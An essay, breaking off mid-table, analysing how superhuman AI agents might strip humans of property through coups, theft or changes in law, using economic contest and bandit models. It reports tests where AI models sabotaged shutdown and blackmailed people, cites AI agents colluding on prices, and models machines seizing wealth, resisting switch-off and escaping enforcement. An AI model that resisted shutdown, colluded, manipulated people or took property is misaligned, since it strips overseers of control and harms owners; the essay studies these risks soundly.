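# Keeping property secure against powerful non-human agents: coups, theft and changes in the law

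## What a property right is, and three ways a stronger agent can defeat it

A property right is a person's entitlement to use a thing, to sell it or give it away, and to keep other people from it. Humans hold nearly all such rights today, directly or through companies and governments. Whether they could keep them is less clear if AI systems become much more capable than people, because a legal right protects its owner only as long as somebody can and will enforce it. A stronger agent could seize the state that enforces the right, take property bit by bit faster than anyone catches the thefts, or bring about a change in the law that makes the property someone else's. How worrying these threats are depends on what keeps property secure now.

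### Legal right and effective control

The economist Yoram Barzel (2012), in *The property rights model*, distinguished two meanings of "property right". A legal right is what the state assigns to a person. An economic right, or effective control, is the person's ability to consume a good or exchange it for something else. Barzel measured that ability "in expected terms", so a bicycle's owner has a weaker economic right to it on a street full of thieves than in a quiet village, even though the legal right is the same.

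The textbook chapter *Economic Property Rights* defines the strength of a right as the probability that a person's choice will go through, measured separately for each person, each attribute of a thing and each kind of right over it. In the chapter's worked example, three people have some control over a piece of land. One of them has rights of strength 1 over the surface, both to use it and to exclude others. His rights over the minerals underneath are weaker (0.6 for use, 0.5 for exclusion), perhaps because the other two tunnel in and he finds it not worth the effort to stop them. He may well be the land's only legal owner. Legal rights usually strengthen control, but on this account they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A thief can use what he has stolen, and a person with every right to walk through a park at night may meet a robber there.

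Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'Economics of Property Rights' Devalues Property and Legal Rights*, objected that control by itself is only possession. In his view, a claim becomes property when a public authority acknowledges it, so any exchange of property involves at least three parties, including the state. The dispute is partly about words, and Barzel (2015), in *What are 'property rights', and why do they matter?*, replied that both of his own notions describe behaviour and neither makes a moral judgment. But Hodgson also argued that people obey the law partly because they think it legitimate, and not only because they have calculated the odds of punishment. If he is right, owners today rely partly on their neighbours' restraint. We can't assume that a very different sort of agent would share that restraint, though one trained on human writing might.

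### What enforcement consists of

In March 2025 BBC News reported, in *Man whose house was 'stolen' gets possession back*, on Mike Hall, a clergyman who owned a terraced house in Luton, England. In 2021, while he was working in Wales, neighbours told him that someone was in the house. He drove back and found a new owner doing building work. An impostor with a driving licence in Hall's name had sold the house for £131,000. The Independent reported that Hall pushed past the man at the door and got inside. But the Land Registry, which keeps the official list of landowners in England and Wales, already showed the buyer as the owner, and the police told Hall they could do nothing further. The Registry eventually restored his name, but when he returned in 2023 he found a family living there on a bogus rental contract. It took until March 2025 for a county court judge to order that he get possession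 within 14 days.

Enforcement here had four parts:

- a record (the register);
- detection (the neighbours, and later a BBC radio programme that obtained the impostor's driving licence);
- a judgment (the county court's);
- force, which stands behind a possession order in case the occupants refuse to leave.

The record was wrong for roughly two years, and the police would not act against the buyer. For most of the next two years, Hall had the legal right to the house but not possession of it. Shareholders depend even more on records and enforcement, because they cannot physically occupy a share. They have only an entry in a register and the expectation that courts will back it.

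Hall's own strength hardly mattered, and owners today need not be strong either. A frail person can own a valuable house because the police and the courts are stronger than anyone likely to want it. *Economic Property Rights* makes the same point about squatters, who are less secure than legal owners because they can expect less help from police and courts, not because they lack deeds as such. An owner's security depends on the strength of the enforcer (whoever detects and punishes takings) relative to the taker.

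An enforcer that is weaker than the agent it is meant to restrain may be unable to protect owners. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses the term "statelessness" for the situation of humans and AI without any third-party enforcer. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task, might bring this about without violence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) suggests that it could predict and neutralise attempts to limit it, or manipulate the humans involved into compliance. Owners would then have to defend their property themselves against a stronger agent. Enforcement can also fail at detection alone, since police who could easily arrest a thief are no use if they never learn of the theft.

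Machines might enforce property rights instead of people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents may be better than people at monitoring and disciplining other agents that act at superhuman speed. If so, a state that wants to catch machine thieves will probably have to employ machine police. That would restore the enforcer's strength, but every owner would then depend on those machines continuing to carry out the court's judgments, and perhaps no human force could compel them to. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which independent AI agents colluded to keep prices above the competitive level. Because these experiments concerned pricing, they are little evidence of whether machine police would side with machine thieves, but they are a reason not to assume that AI systems will check each other just because they are separate.

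### Who counts as a powerful non-human agent

An agent type is a class of actors with similar abilities and needs. Humans are one type. Corporations are another, and they are the powerful non-human agents that already exist. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek models people and machines alike as entities that absorb resources and supply labour. He calls high-tech corporations "harbingers" of artificial agents. These corporations accumulate wealth and absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, while their shareholders have very limited control.

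The comparison between corporations and AI systems is limited because an AI system's decisions need not reduce to human decisions. A corporation's ultimately do, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out. The people who make them can go to prison, and they own houses and pensions under the same laws as everyone else.

AI systems count as agents in this sense only to the extent that they do more than answer questions. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* gives the usual criteria, which are that the system behaves autonomously, senses its environment, acts on it and pursues goals. Hadfield and Koh's example is an agent that receives $100,000 and a general instruction to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent has to open accounts, buy, sell and bargain. It can have effective control of an account, but it cannot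 own the money in it, because current law generally treats AI systems as tools or products. Korinek (2018) draws a similar distinction in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, where he contrasts property rights with "who determines de-facto resource allocation". *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the line between managing someone else's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice".

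### Why an AI system may seek resources

None of this threatens owners unless AI systems have a use for property. The standard reason to think they would is instrumental convergence, an idea that Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) made prominent. Some things help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek them. Money, energy, computing power and staying in operation are obvious candidates.

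Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make the idea precise. His agent faces a series of choices, and from any situation $t$ it can reach some set $L(t)$ of lotteries, that is, probability distributions over final outcomes. The situation is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in the set:

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in L(t)} u(l)$$

Adding lotteries to the set an agent can choose from cannot lower its maximum expected utility, whatever its utility function $u$. An agent with more money can usually do everything it could do before, since it can leave the money unspent, and some new things too. So it need not be greedy in the human sense to benefit from more money. A system will do at least as well with a larger budget whether it wants to prove theorems or plant trees.

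Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but also a serious limit on what it predicts. Often each of two options offers possibilities that the other lacks. If an agent must choose between a copper mine and a newspaper, for example, nobody can say which it will prefer without knowing what it ultimately wants. He argues that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is awkward for property owners, because enforcement is likely to be weakest against those same agents.

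Even when stealing would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not steal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He thinks AI systems could have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause needless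 harm.

Thorstad's distinctions seem right, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. A model's answer about a hypothetical shows that it can recognise the decent thing to do, but not what it would do given a real opportunity. Hadfield and Koh cite tests that come closer to measuring behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude showed a tendency to blackmail people it took to be trying to shut it down. These were still only tests, and they concerned self-preservation rather than property.

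More importantly, Thorstad argues against the most extreme of the three claims, and owners can lose a great deal even if that claim is false. Banks need vaults because a few people would rob them, even though most never would. An AI system that overthrows a government to take its citizens' wealth has to be nearly as ruthless as the agents Thorstad doubts will exist. Steady, small-scale theft requires only that some AI systems sometimes weigh a gain above the owner's loss.

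### Three routes, and the lawful alternative

Seizing the state defeats record, detection, judgment and force together. Whoever commands the police, the courts and the Land Registry can take property without forging a driving licence. Owners may keep their legal rights in name for years afterwards, but only for as long as the new ruler allows.

A stronger agent can also take property in small amounts without overthrowing the state. It may avoid detection, corrupt the record as Hall's impostor did, or take amounts too small for anyone to bring to court. The victims keep their legal rights but gradually lose effective control of their property. The quantity to watch here is the loss rate, the share of a group's wealth that others take each year. A group that loses 2% a year and makes no new gains has 98% of its wealth after one year and about half after 35.

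When a change in the law defeats a property right, the owner loses the legal right first and then control, which the courts and police help to take away. A legislature could, for instance, tax land at a rate that only machine-run businesses can afford. Detecting the change doesn't protect owners, because nobody has committed a crime. The milder form is legislative capture, where an agent has enough influence over lawmakers that the laws serve it at others' expense.

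These routes can overlap, since an agent that controls the legislature has little need for a coup, but they require different defences. A loyal army can stop a coup but not theft by forged signature, and better identity checks can't stop a change in the law.

All three are forms of expropriation, meaning the taking of property without agreed payment, by force, fraud or law. Humans' share of resources could also shrink without expropriation. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) distinguishes the two cases. Machines could come to command resources "within our system of property rights" by starting with an endowment, or by accumulating faster because they are more productive or more patient. They could also do so outside that system, by using superior intelligence to extract rents or by using brute force, as with computer viruses.

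Machines could lawfully come to own a much larger share of wealth. Suppose, as an invented example, that humans own 90% of all wealth and machines own 10%, and that human wealth grows by 2% a year and machine wealth by 10%. After about 29 years, each group owns half. Humans are then about 78% richer than they were at the start. Nobody has stolen anything from them, so stronger police would not prevent this outcome, though some people may still object to it.

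Legislation is hard to place in Korinek's division, because lobbying and the transfer it produces are both lawful. Whether the owner agreed is probably the better test. A farmer who sells her field to a machine-run company at a price she accepts has exercised her property right, but she has no such choice if she loses the field to a confiscatory tax. Hard bargaining by a far cleverer buyer lies somewhere between the two. Korinek places rent extraction outside the system, which suggests that he would not count all such bargaining as ordinary trade.

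### AI as taker and AI as instrument

On any of these routes, an AI system may take property for itself, or a person or company may use the system to take it. The BBC obtained recordings of a man who claimed to be Hall and instructed solicitors to sell the house. If a fraudster had an AI system make those calls, it would still be theft by a human with better tools. The proceeds would go to a human, the police could look for a suspect who fears prison, and the total that humans own would stay the same. If an AI system sold the house to pay for its own computing power, wealth would leave human control, and it is not obvious whom a court could punish. Hadfield and Koh note that making AI agents liable for damage in their own name would require them to hold assets that a court can seize, and that the identity and registration systems needed for this do not yet exist for AI agents.

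Some cases will be mixed. The agent told to make $1 million might succeed through a fraud that its user never had in mind. The user has the money, so in terms of how wealth is divided, the AI system was an instrument. But no human chose the fraud, so the threat of punishment could not have deterred anyone at the moment of decision. Hadfield and Koh also observe that few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control.

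## When a stronger agent takes and when it trades

Without an enforcer, neither prison nor a damages claim can deter anyone. If a weaker and a stronger agent want the same wealth, each keeps only what it can defend from the other. How much the weaker agent keeps depends partly on how reliably the stronger one wins fights, and partly on whether it has any reason not to start a fight.

### What the weaker side keeps in a fight

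Economists usually model such a fight as a contest in which each side puts in some strength. If the weaker side has strength $a$ and the stronger side has strength $b$, the weaker side's share of the prize is

$$p = \frac{a^m}{a^m + b^m}$$

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, interprets $p$ as either a side's share of the prize or its probability of winning all of it. The exponent $m$ measures how much greater strength improves a side's result. If one side is nine times as strong as the other, the weaker side's $p$ is 25% with $m = 0.5$, 10% with $m = 1$ (the same as its share of total strength), and 1.2% with $m = 2$. As $m$ rises without limit, the stronger side's $p$ approaches 100%.

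Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived formulas of this kind from axioms, chiefly the requirement that a contest between two parties should not depend on the strength of anyone outside it. The axioms don't determine the value of $m$ in any real conflict, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates. They interpret a higher $m$ as less luck in the outcome. On that reading, $m$ would probably be high in a fight with a superintelligence, since a lot of the luck in human wars comes from bad information and blunders.

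The weaker side does better if defending gives it an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas allow for this by weighting the two sides' strengths differently. If the weights are 0.9 for the defender and 0.1 for the attacker, a defender outmatched nine to one gets half at $m = 1$ and 10% at $m = 2$.

The weaker side may also keep something because the victor can't find everything. In the formula above, a side that puts in no strength loses everything, and Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because it costs the victor something to locate and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. He proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two strengths, where $k$ plays a part similar to that of $m$:

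$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(b-a)}}$$

In Hirshleifer's numerical example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The second side gives up without a fight and still keeps 6.7%. Hirshleifer thought this version suited conflicts where there are refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired. Those conditions seem unlikely to hold against an AI system that can search every land register and bank record. The formula also implies that humans could lose ground even if their strength grew at the same rate as the machines'. With $k = 0.04$, strengths of 9 and 1 leave the weaker side with 42%, but strengths of 90 and 10 leave it with 4%.

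### The paradox of power

So far the two strengths have been fixed, but in practice each side decides how much of its resources to devote to fighting. Hirshleifer (*The Paradox of Power*, 1991) argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. A poor side gives up little by making weapons instead of goods, and it stands to win part of its rival's much larger output. He used this to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

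Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a simple model in which each side divides its resources between guns and butter. All the butter goes into a common pool, and the guns determine how it is split. If the two sides are equally productive, each spends $m/(m+1)$ times their average resources on guns. With resources of 12 and 8 and $m = 1$, each spends 5 on guns. Together they produce 10 units of butter and get 5 each, even though one side started with 50% more resources.

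This equal split has a limit, because the poorer side can't spend more than it has. At $m = 1$, an equal split requires the poorer side to have more than a third of the richer side's resources, so it doesn't hold when the gap is nine to one. But the paradox still holds in a weaker form. If we solve the same model for resources of 9 and 1, the poorer side spends everything on guns and the richer side spends about 2.2 on them. The poorer side then gets 32% of the butter, having started with 10% of the resources. Its share falls to 17% at $m = 2$ and to about 10% at $m = 3$, and beyond that the richer side gains at its expense. This fits Hirshleifer's general conclusion that the paradox fails once conflict is decisive enough.

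A difference in productivity works in the same direction. If both sides have equal resources, $m = 1$, and machines are four times as good as humans at making butter, humans win two-thirds of the total. This is because machines give up four times as much butter as humans do for each gun they make.

I think these results should give human owners little comfort. The model assumes that a unit of resources buys both sides the same fighting strength, but an AI system that is better at making goods is probably better at making weapons too. The model also treats each fight as separate from the next. *Fighting Against the Odds* drops that assumption and lets the winner gain an "incumbency edge", such as control of the army and the police. The prize then includes an advantage in every later struggle, and fighting may become more intense as the sides become less equal. A stronger agent that expects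 one victory to end the conflict permanently has reason to spend much more than 2.2 units on winning.

### The jungle

In the contest models, even a weak side can gain some chance of success by committing resources. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) removes that chance by ranking all agents by strength and letting a stronger agent take anything a weaker one has, without using up any resources. An allocation is an equilibrium when no agent both wants and is able to take what a weaker agent holds.

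In the simplest example, there are as many houses as people, and each person can use only one. The strongest person takes their favorite house, the second strongest takes their favorite of the rest, and this continues down to the weakest, who gets the last one left. If a human and a much stronger machine want the same house, the human doesn't get it.

The outcome is efficient in the economist's sense, since no reshuffle could help one person without hurting another. Piccione and Rubinstein stress how closely this resembles a market. In a second example, a chief owns all the houses and cares only about gold, and the merchants who want the houses have different amounts of gold. The richest merchant gets first pick, just as the strongest did in the jungle. A rich but frail owner would therefore go from first pick to last if the jungle's rules replaced the market's. Strength need not be physical.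 Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a textbook treatment of the same model, include rank, charm and rhetoric, and a superintelligence might be very good at rhetoric.

Weaker agents keep property only because stronger agents want a limited amount. Suppose there are 100 plots of land and a machine can use 60. It takes the best 60, and humans share the worst 40. If it can always use one more plot, it takes all 100. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without limits on consumption, the strongest agent would get everything. They defend the limits by arguing that a person can physically consume only so much, but they also concede that people's desire for wealth has no plausible limit.

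*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) models an AI system in a "jungle" economy, where stronger agents can take from weaker ones. The machine's goal is to make paperclips, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example of an arbitrary goal. If the machine is stronger than every human, and would still gain from a little more even when it had nearly everything, then in the only equilibrium it owns everything. Giving it a modest goal may not help much. Gans repeats Bostrom's point that a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be entirely sure of its count, and might use more and more resources checking it.

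Which property a stronger agent wants also depends on technology. A machine that makes paperclips has no use for a forest today, but it would if it learned to make them out of wood. So owners can't count on keeping their property just because a stronger agent leaves it alone now.

The jungle model leaves out some protections that weak owners have in practice. In the model, agents lose nothing by using power, and the weak can't band together. Strong agents might also spare a weak owner to avoid setting a precedent that a still stronger agent could use against them. But market pressure alone is not enough to protect weak owners. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a market mechanism would stop a paperclip maximiser, because other agents would bid more and more to prevent production as it came to threaten their welfare. This depends on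 "a more-or-less level playing field", where agents have to take each other's welfare into account, and weak owners would not have one.

### Punishment and flight

Wealth in the jungle is already there to be taken, but most real wealth has to be produced again every year, so an agent that takes everything now may find less to take later. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson argues from this that a superintelligence might restrain itself even if it cared nothing for human welfare. Anderson and McChesney's "Raid or Trade?" applied a similar comparison of costs to dealings between white settlers and Native Americans. Thompson imagines a machine that wants zinc, which humans own, and goes through four cases, each with humans in a weaker position than the last.

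In the first case, humans can still punish theft. The machine would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it trades if it expects humans to carry out the punishment. They will do so only if punishing costs them less than letting the theft go. If a theft does £5 million of damage and recovering the zinc would cost £8 million, the threat isn't credible and the machine steals. This is a little too pessimistic about states, which often spend more on prosecuting a thief than he took, in order to deter future thefts. Thompson's game omits this motive because it includes only one theft.

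In the second case, the machine is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and humans can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The machine can take everything once, after which people leave, or it can "skim", taking little enough that they stay. If it is patient enough, it skims. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which strong agents compete by offering to take less.

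People with portable skills would benefit most from being able to flee to a rival. Owners of land or mineral deposits could flee only by abandoning them. The case also requires a rival that would take less and doesn't collude with the first machine. Thompson acknowledges that collusion would put humans in his next case, where they face a single power and have nowhere to go.

### The monopolist and its tax

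Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything because another bandit will soon take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit, who expects to rob the same village every year, does better by taking only part of the harvest, so that the villagers have a reason to plant again. Olson called a ruler's stake in what its subjects will produce an "encompassing interest".

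To see when this restrains a machine, let $G$ be what it gets from a one-off grab of everything, $T$ what it gets each year from a moderate tax, and $R$ what it gets each year after a grab. Its discount factor $\delta$ is the value it puts on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth

$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

A grab brings in $G$ at once and $R$ in every later year, which is worth

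$$G + \frac{\delta R}{1-\delta}$$

The machine taxes if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ gives $T \geq G(1-\delta) + \delta R$, and rearranging gives $\delta(G-R) \geq G-T$. So, as long as $G$ is larger than $R$, taxing pays when

$$\delta \geq \frac{G-T}{G-R}$$

With $G = 100$, $T = 40$ and $R = 10$, the machine needs a discount factor of at least $60/90$, or 0.67. This isn't a demanding condition, since a human investor with that discount factor would turn down anything that paid less than 50% a year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

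I think this is too quick, even on the model's own terms, and the objection isn't specific to machines. The discount factor depends on more than lifespan, so high returns on investment or an insecure position can make even an immortal machine behave like a roving bandit. If the machine can invest what it takes in more chips and power stations and earn 60% a year, a gain next year is worth only 0.625 of the same gain now, and it should take now. If it has a discount factor of 0.8 but sees a one-in-five chance each year of losing its position, it will act as though the factor were 0.64.

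Patience can also make a strong agent more aggressive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a fight can change the two sides' positions far into the future, which a series of short-term settlements can't do. An agent that cares a lot about the future may therefore fight now, even if settling would leave it better off this year. Thompson's argument applies to a different situation, in which the monopolist has already won and gains no security by ruining its subjects. A machine that humans could still defeat, or replace with a rival machine, might become much more secure by ruining them. So a patient machine is probably more dangerous to owners before it becomes dominant than afterwards.

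Several researchers have suggested making AI systems safer by building them to care only about the short term, in the hope that they would be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a short-sighted machine that did become powerful would seize property instead of taxing it. He is right about a machine that already has power, but the proposals aim to prevent it from gaining that power, and his model gives no way to weigh that benefit against the harm he describes.

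Thompson adds that the monopolist might limit its own powers, because a ruler who commits to a fixed tax schedule can encourage subjects to invest more and may then collect more tax. But nobody could force the machine to keep its promise. Humans would have to infer from its past conduct that it still found the promise worth keeping.

### When the property is worth more without its owners

All of this depends on the tax bringing in more each year than the machine would get after a grab. Thompson assumes that it does, because robbed humans produce less zinc. But the machine could also work the seized land itself. Here is how the required discount factor changes as the yield after a grab goes up, with $G = 100$ and $T = 40$ as before:

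| Yearly yield after a grab ($R$) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 50 | None |

At $R = 50$ the formula gives 1.2, and no discount factor can be above 1, so the machine will grab however patient it is. Grabbing gets it 100 instead of 40 in the first year and 50 instead of 40 in every year after that.

Thompson's main conclusion is that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't punish, they can't leave, and the machine is short-sighted. But when $R$ is above $T$, the first two are enough.

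$R$ also seems likely to rise over time. The tax a machine can collect depends on how much humans produce, whereas its income from seized land depends on how good machines are at using land. If $R$ starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year while $T$ stays at 40, $R$ overtakes $T$ in the eighth year. Owners who were safe under a rational autocrat for seven years would then have only its goodwill to protect them.

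Thompson replies in a footnote that even if a superintelligence is better than humans at producing zinc, its time may be better spent on something else. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of machine time can produce either 10 kilograms of zinc or research worth £100, while an hour of human time can produce 1 kilogram of zinc or research worth £1. Each kilogram costs the machine £10 of research and the human £1. The machine does better if it sticks to research and lets humans produce the zinc.

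The reply is that $R$ in the formula should be net of what the machine's time could have earned elsewhere. If the seized land yields 50, but working it takes machine time that would have earned 30 in research, then $R$ is 20, the required discount factor is 0.75, and a reasonably patient machine taxes after all.

The reply works when machine time is scarce, but it gets weaker as machines become cheap to build and copy. If the machine can put up another data centre and some robots to work the land, and they cost it only 5 a year, then $R$ is 45 and it takes the land. Land is an irreproducible factor, meaning nobody can make more of it, so it becomes the scarce input as machines multiply, and humans take up quite a lot of it. A hectare that feeds a zinc miner's family can't also hold solar panels. Comparative advantage guarantees that the miner has a relatively best use for his hour, but it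 doesn't guarantee that the hour is worth more to the machine than the hectare.

A machine that wanted human labour might not protect human property, because it could seize the land and keep the people on it as workers. Thompson himself discusses this possibility, and says an enslaving superintelligence would be a "rational slave-owner" that provided food, healthcare and education insofar as they increased output. That may avoid the worst catastrophe, but the humans would own nothing. To conclude that their property would be secure, one also has to assume that people produce enough extra when they own things to make up for what the machine gives up by letting them. This is often true of humans working for humans, but it might not be true of workers whom a superintelligence could watch constantly.

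### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case is a machine that meets humans only once. It gains nothing from their future output, so one would expect it to take everything. To show how humans might prevent this, he cites the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. Producers there could make raiding unprofitable for stronger raiders by keeping little on hand to steal. A raider who wanted more had to provide goods on credit and come back for payment.

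In Thompson's version humans move first. If they produce a large stock of zinc, the machine steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is hardly anything to steal, and the machine has to choose between ignoring them and paying now for zinc that they will make later. Let $E$ be what the trade is worth to the machine, $I$ what it gets by ignoring humans and looking elsewhere, and $\beta$ its discount factor over the time it has to wait. It pays in advance if

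$$\beta \geq \frac{I}{E}$$

If the trade is worth 50 to the machine and ignoring humans is worth 40, the machine trades only when its patience, $\beta$, is at least 0.8. Humans then deliver as promised, because otherwise the machine would return and take what little they had. If the machine is less patient, it leaves humans alone, and they stay at subsistence.

The argument shows that a strong agent may trade with weak ones without an enforcer or any prospect of future dealings, but this defence protects only things that don't exist yet. A farmer who expects to be robbed can refuse to plant next year's crop, but her field can still be taken. The same is true of other land, houses, gold, mineral deposits and a shareholder's claim on an existing factory, so the defence would leave most of what humans own unprotected.

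Even future output is safe only if nobody can force people to produce it. In his closing comments on the jungle model, Ariel Rubinstein answers the suggestion that labour is different from other goods by pointing to the long history of slavery. The advance payment can also be stolen. Thompson's game excludes this by ending when humans deliver the zinc, but a real machine could take its payment back afterwards.

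Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop. This would work only if humans had something the machine valued, and the machine would then have to decide whether to pay for it or take it.

### Whether an AI system could trust its own sub-agents

The four cases concern what a strong machine would do with its strength. Gans asks whether a machine that began with none would choose to acquire any. He first shows how this could go wrong with a paperclip machine that can use resources to become stronger and then take the holdings of everyone weaker than itself. It uses what it took from the weakest people to become strong enough to rob the next weakest. If every step brings in more than it uses up, the machine carries on until it has everything.

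He then adds two assumptions. A machine can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip machine now has the same problem as the humans who built it. A power specialist would have different goals, would want more than the paperclip machine could spare, and would be stronger. It would take the paperclip machine's resources and put everything into gaining more power, leaving nothing for paperclips, so the paperclip machine never switches it on. The paperclip machine is willing to switch on research specialists, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them.

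If this is right, the machine stays weak and has to get what it wants through voluntary trade. Gans concludes that humans "cannot be made worse off" by its existence.

Gans argues that the paperclip machine could not safely rely on a specialist designed to hand over whatever it seized, because the specialist could never be certain that its job was done. As long as it saw some chance that more power would be needed, it would keep accumulating power and resist being switched off, using resources that the paperclip machine wanted for paperclips. Humans have the same difficulty in writing down goals for machines, and Gans sees no strong reason to think a machine would find it easier.

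Gans is more worried about what he calls an integrated AI. If a machine can become more powerful while keeping its original goals, it has no separate agent to fear, and taking everything becomes possible again. He says his paper can't settle whether such a machine is possible, and he recommends that researchers concentrate on this question. Thompson assumes that his superintelligence can control any sub-agents it creates.

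I find the integrated case easier to imagine than Gans's assumptions suggest, because software can be copied. A machine that ran a thousand copies of itself, all with the goal of filling the world with paperclips, would have much more capacity to take things. By Gans's definition, it would have no control problem with its copies, because they would share its interests. Gans's argument is stronger if each copy cares about the paperclips it makes itself, or if training a copy to be good at seizing resources tends to change its goals.

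Competition would weaken the restraint too. Gans's model starts with only one AI system. If there were several, a paperclip machine that declined to build a power specialist might lose its resources to a rival that had taken the risk. Humans are in a similar position when they decide whether to build powerful AI systems they aren't sure they can control, and fear of losing to someone else is a common reason for going ahead.

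## Whether many strong agents would protect weak owners for fear of precedent

A machine with rivals has reason to be aggressive, but it also owns things that the rivals could take. If several machines want to invest and trade with each other, each needs some assurance that the others won't rob it, and robbing humans might weaken that assurance. This suggests an argument for why weak owners might be safe:

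- Strong agents need secure property among themselves.
- When they rob one group, all the other owners have more reason to fear that they will be next.
- So strong agents do better if they leave the weak group alone.

Fear of precedent could in principle protect people who do no work and live off shares and rent, because it doesn't depend on their being useful. A ruler who lives off taxes, by contrast, loses his reason to spare his subjects once their land is worth more without them.

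### From Hanson's retirees to Assadi's Alaska

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compares humans to someone choosing a country to retire in. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will have little to sell but will have savings to live on, as a retiree does. A retiree looks for low prices, people she likes and protection from theft, not for feeble inhabitants or particular answers to surveys about values. Hanson thought his students had missed the main issue when most of them said they wanted stupid, short-lived robots that were easy to kill. He thought the same of two dozen experts at a workshop, who mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values.

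Hanson attached the condition that robots use "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. He didn't explain why they would. The comparison with human retirees also leaves out that workers have reasons to protect retirees, because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, gives a reason why strong agents might protect weak owners. It starts from the case where a machine gains by robbing and replacing a person, which assumes that only the two of them are involved. In a large group, law amounts to a promise by the members who hold most of the power to side with whoever is attacked. A would-be robber has to recruit a majority to break that promise, and anyone it approaches may report it. Even if it succeeds, the winners belong to a smaller group that has shown it will rob minorities, and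 some of them will be in the next minority. Others may be confident of staying on the winning side, but the robber still needs the support of those who aren't.

Neither obstacle depends on kindness, which a machine might lack. It is hard to tell, though, how much either one prevents theft among humans. Nobody robs left-handed people as a group, but that could be due to sympathy as much as to law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* proposes looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. It suggests that these people usually fare much better than they would without law, but this is only an impression.

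*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives the fullest version of the argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mostly because the economy would suffer once nobody trusted property rights.

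He calls secure property a focal point, a rule that agents follow because each expects the others to follow it. On his account, it doesn't rest on affection or human instinct. Hunter-gatherers generally made skilled hunters share their kills, through ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. If humans learned to respect property because it was useful, machines could too. But the same evidence shows that groups can coordinate on very different rules about who owns what, some of which would be bad for humans.

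Assadi relies mainly on Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, to estimate the size of the damage. He said on episode 48 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, in February 2026, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia also had a civil war in those years. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from almost every kind of owner, so the collapse doesn't tell us much about what would happen if strong agents robbed only one group.

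### How large the deterrent has to be

A simple model shows how much damage the argument needs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Humans hold a share $H$ of all wealth and machines hold the rest, $1-H$. After a grab the machines own everything, but they expect to lose a fraction $L$ of it to the insecurity that the grab creates, through later robberies, spending on guards and investments that nobody dares to make. The grab leaves them worse off if

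$$1 - L < 1 - H$$

which means that $L$ has to be larger than $H$. Here is what happens with $L$ at 5%:

| Humans' share ($H$) | Machines' share before the grab | Machines' share after it, less losses | Does the grab pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% | No |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | Yes |

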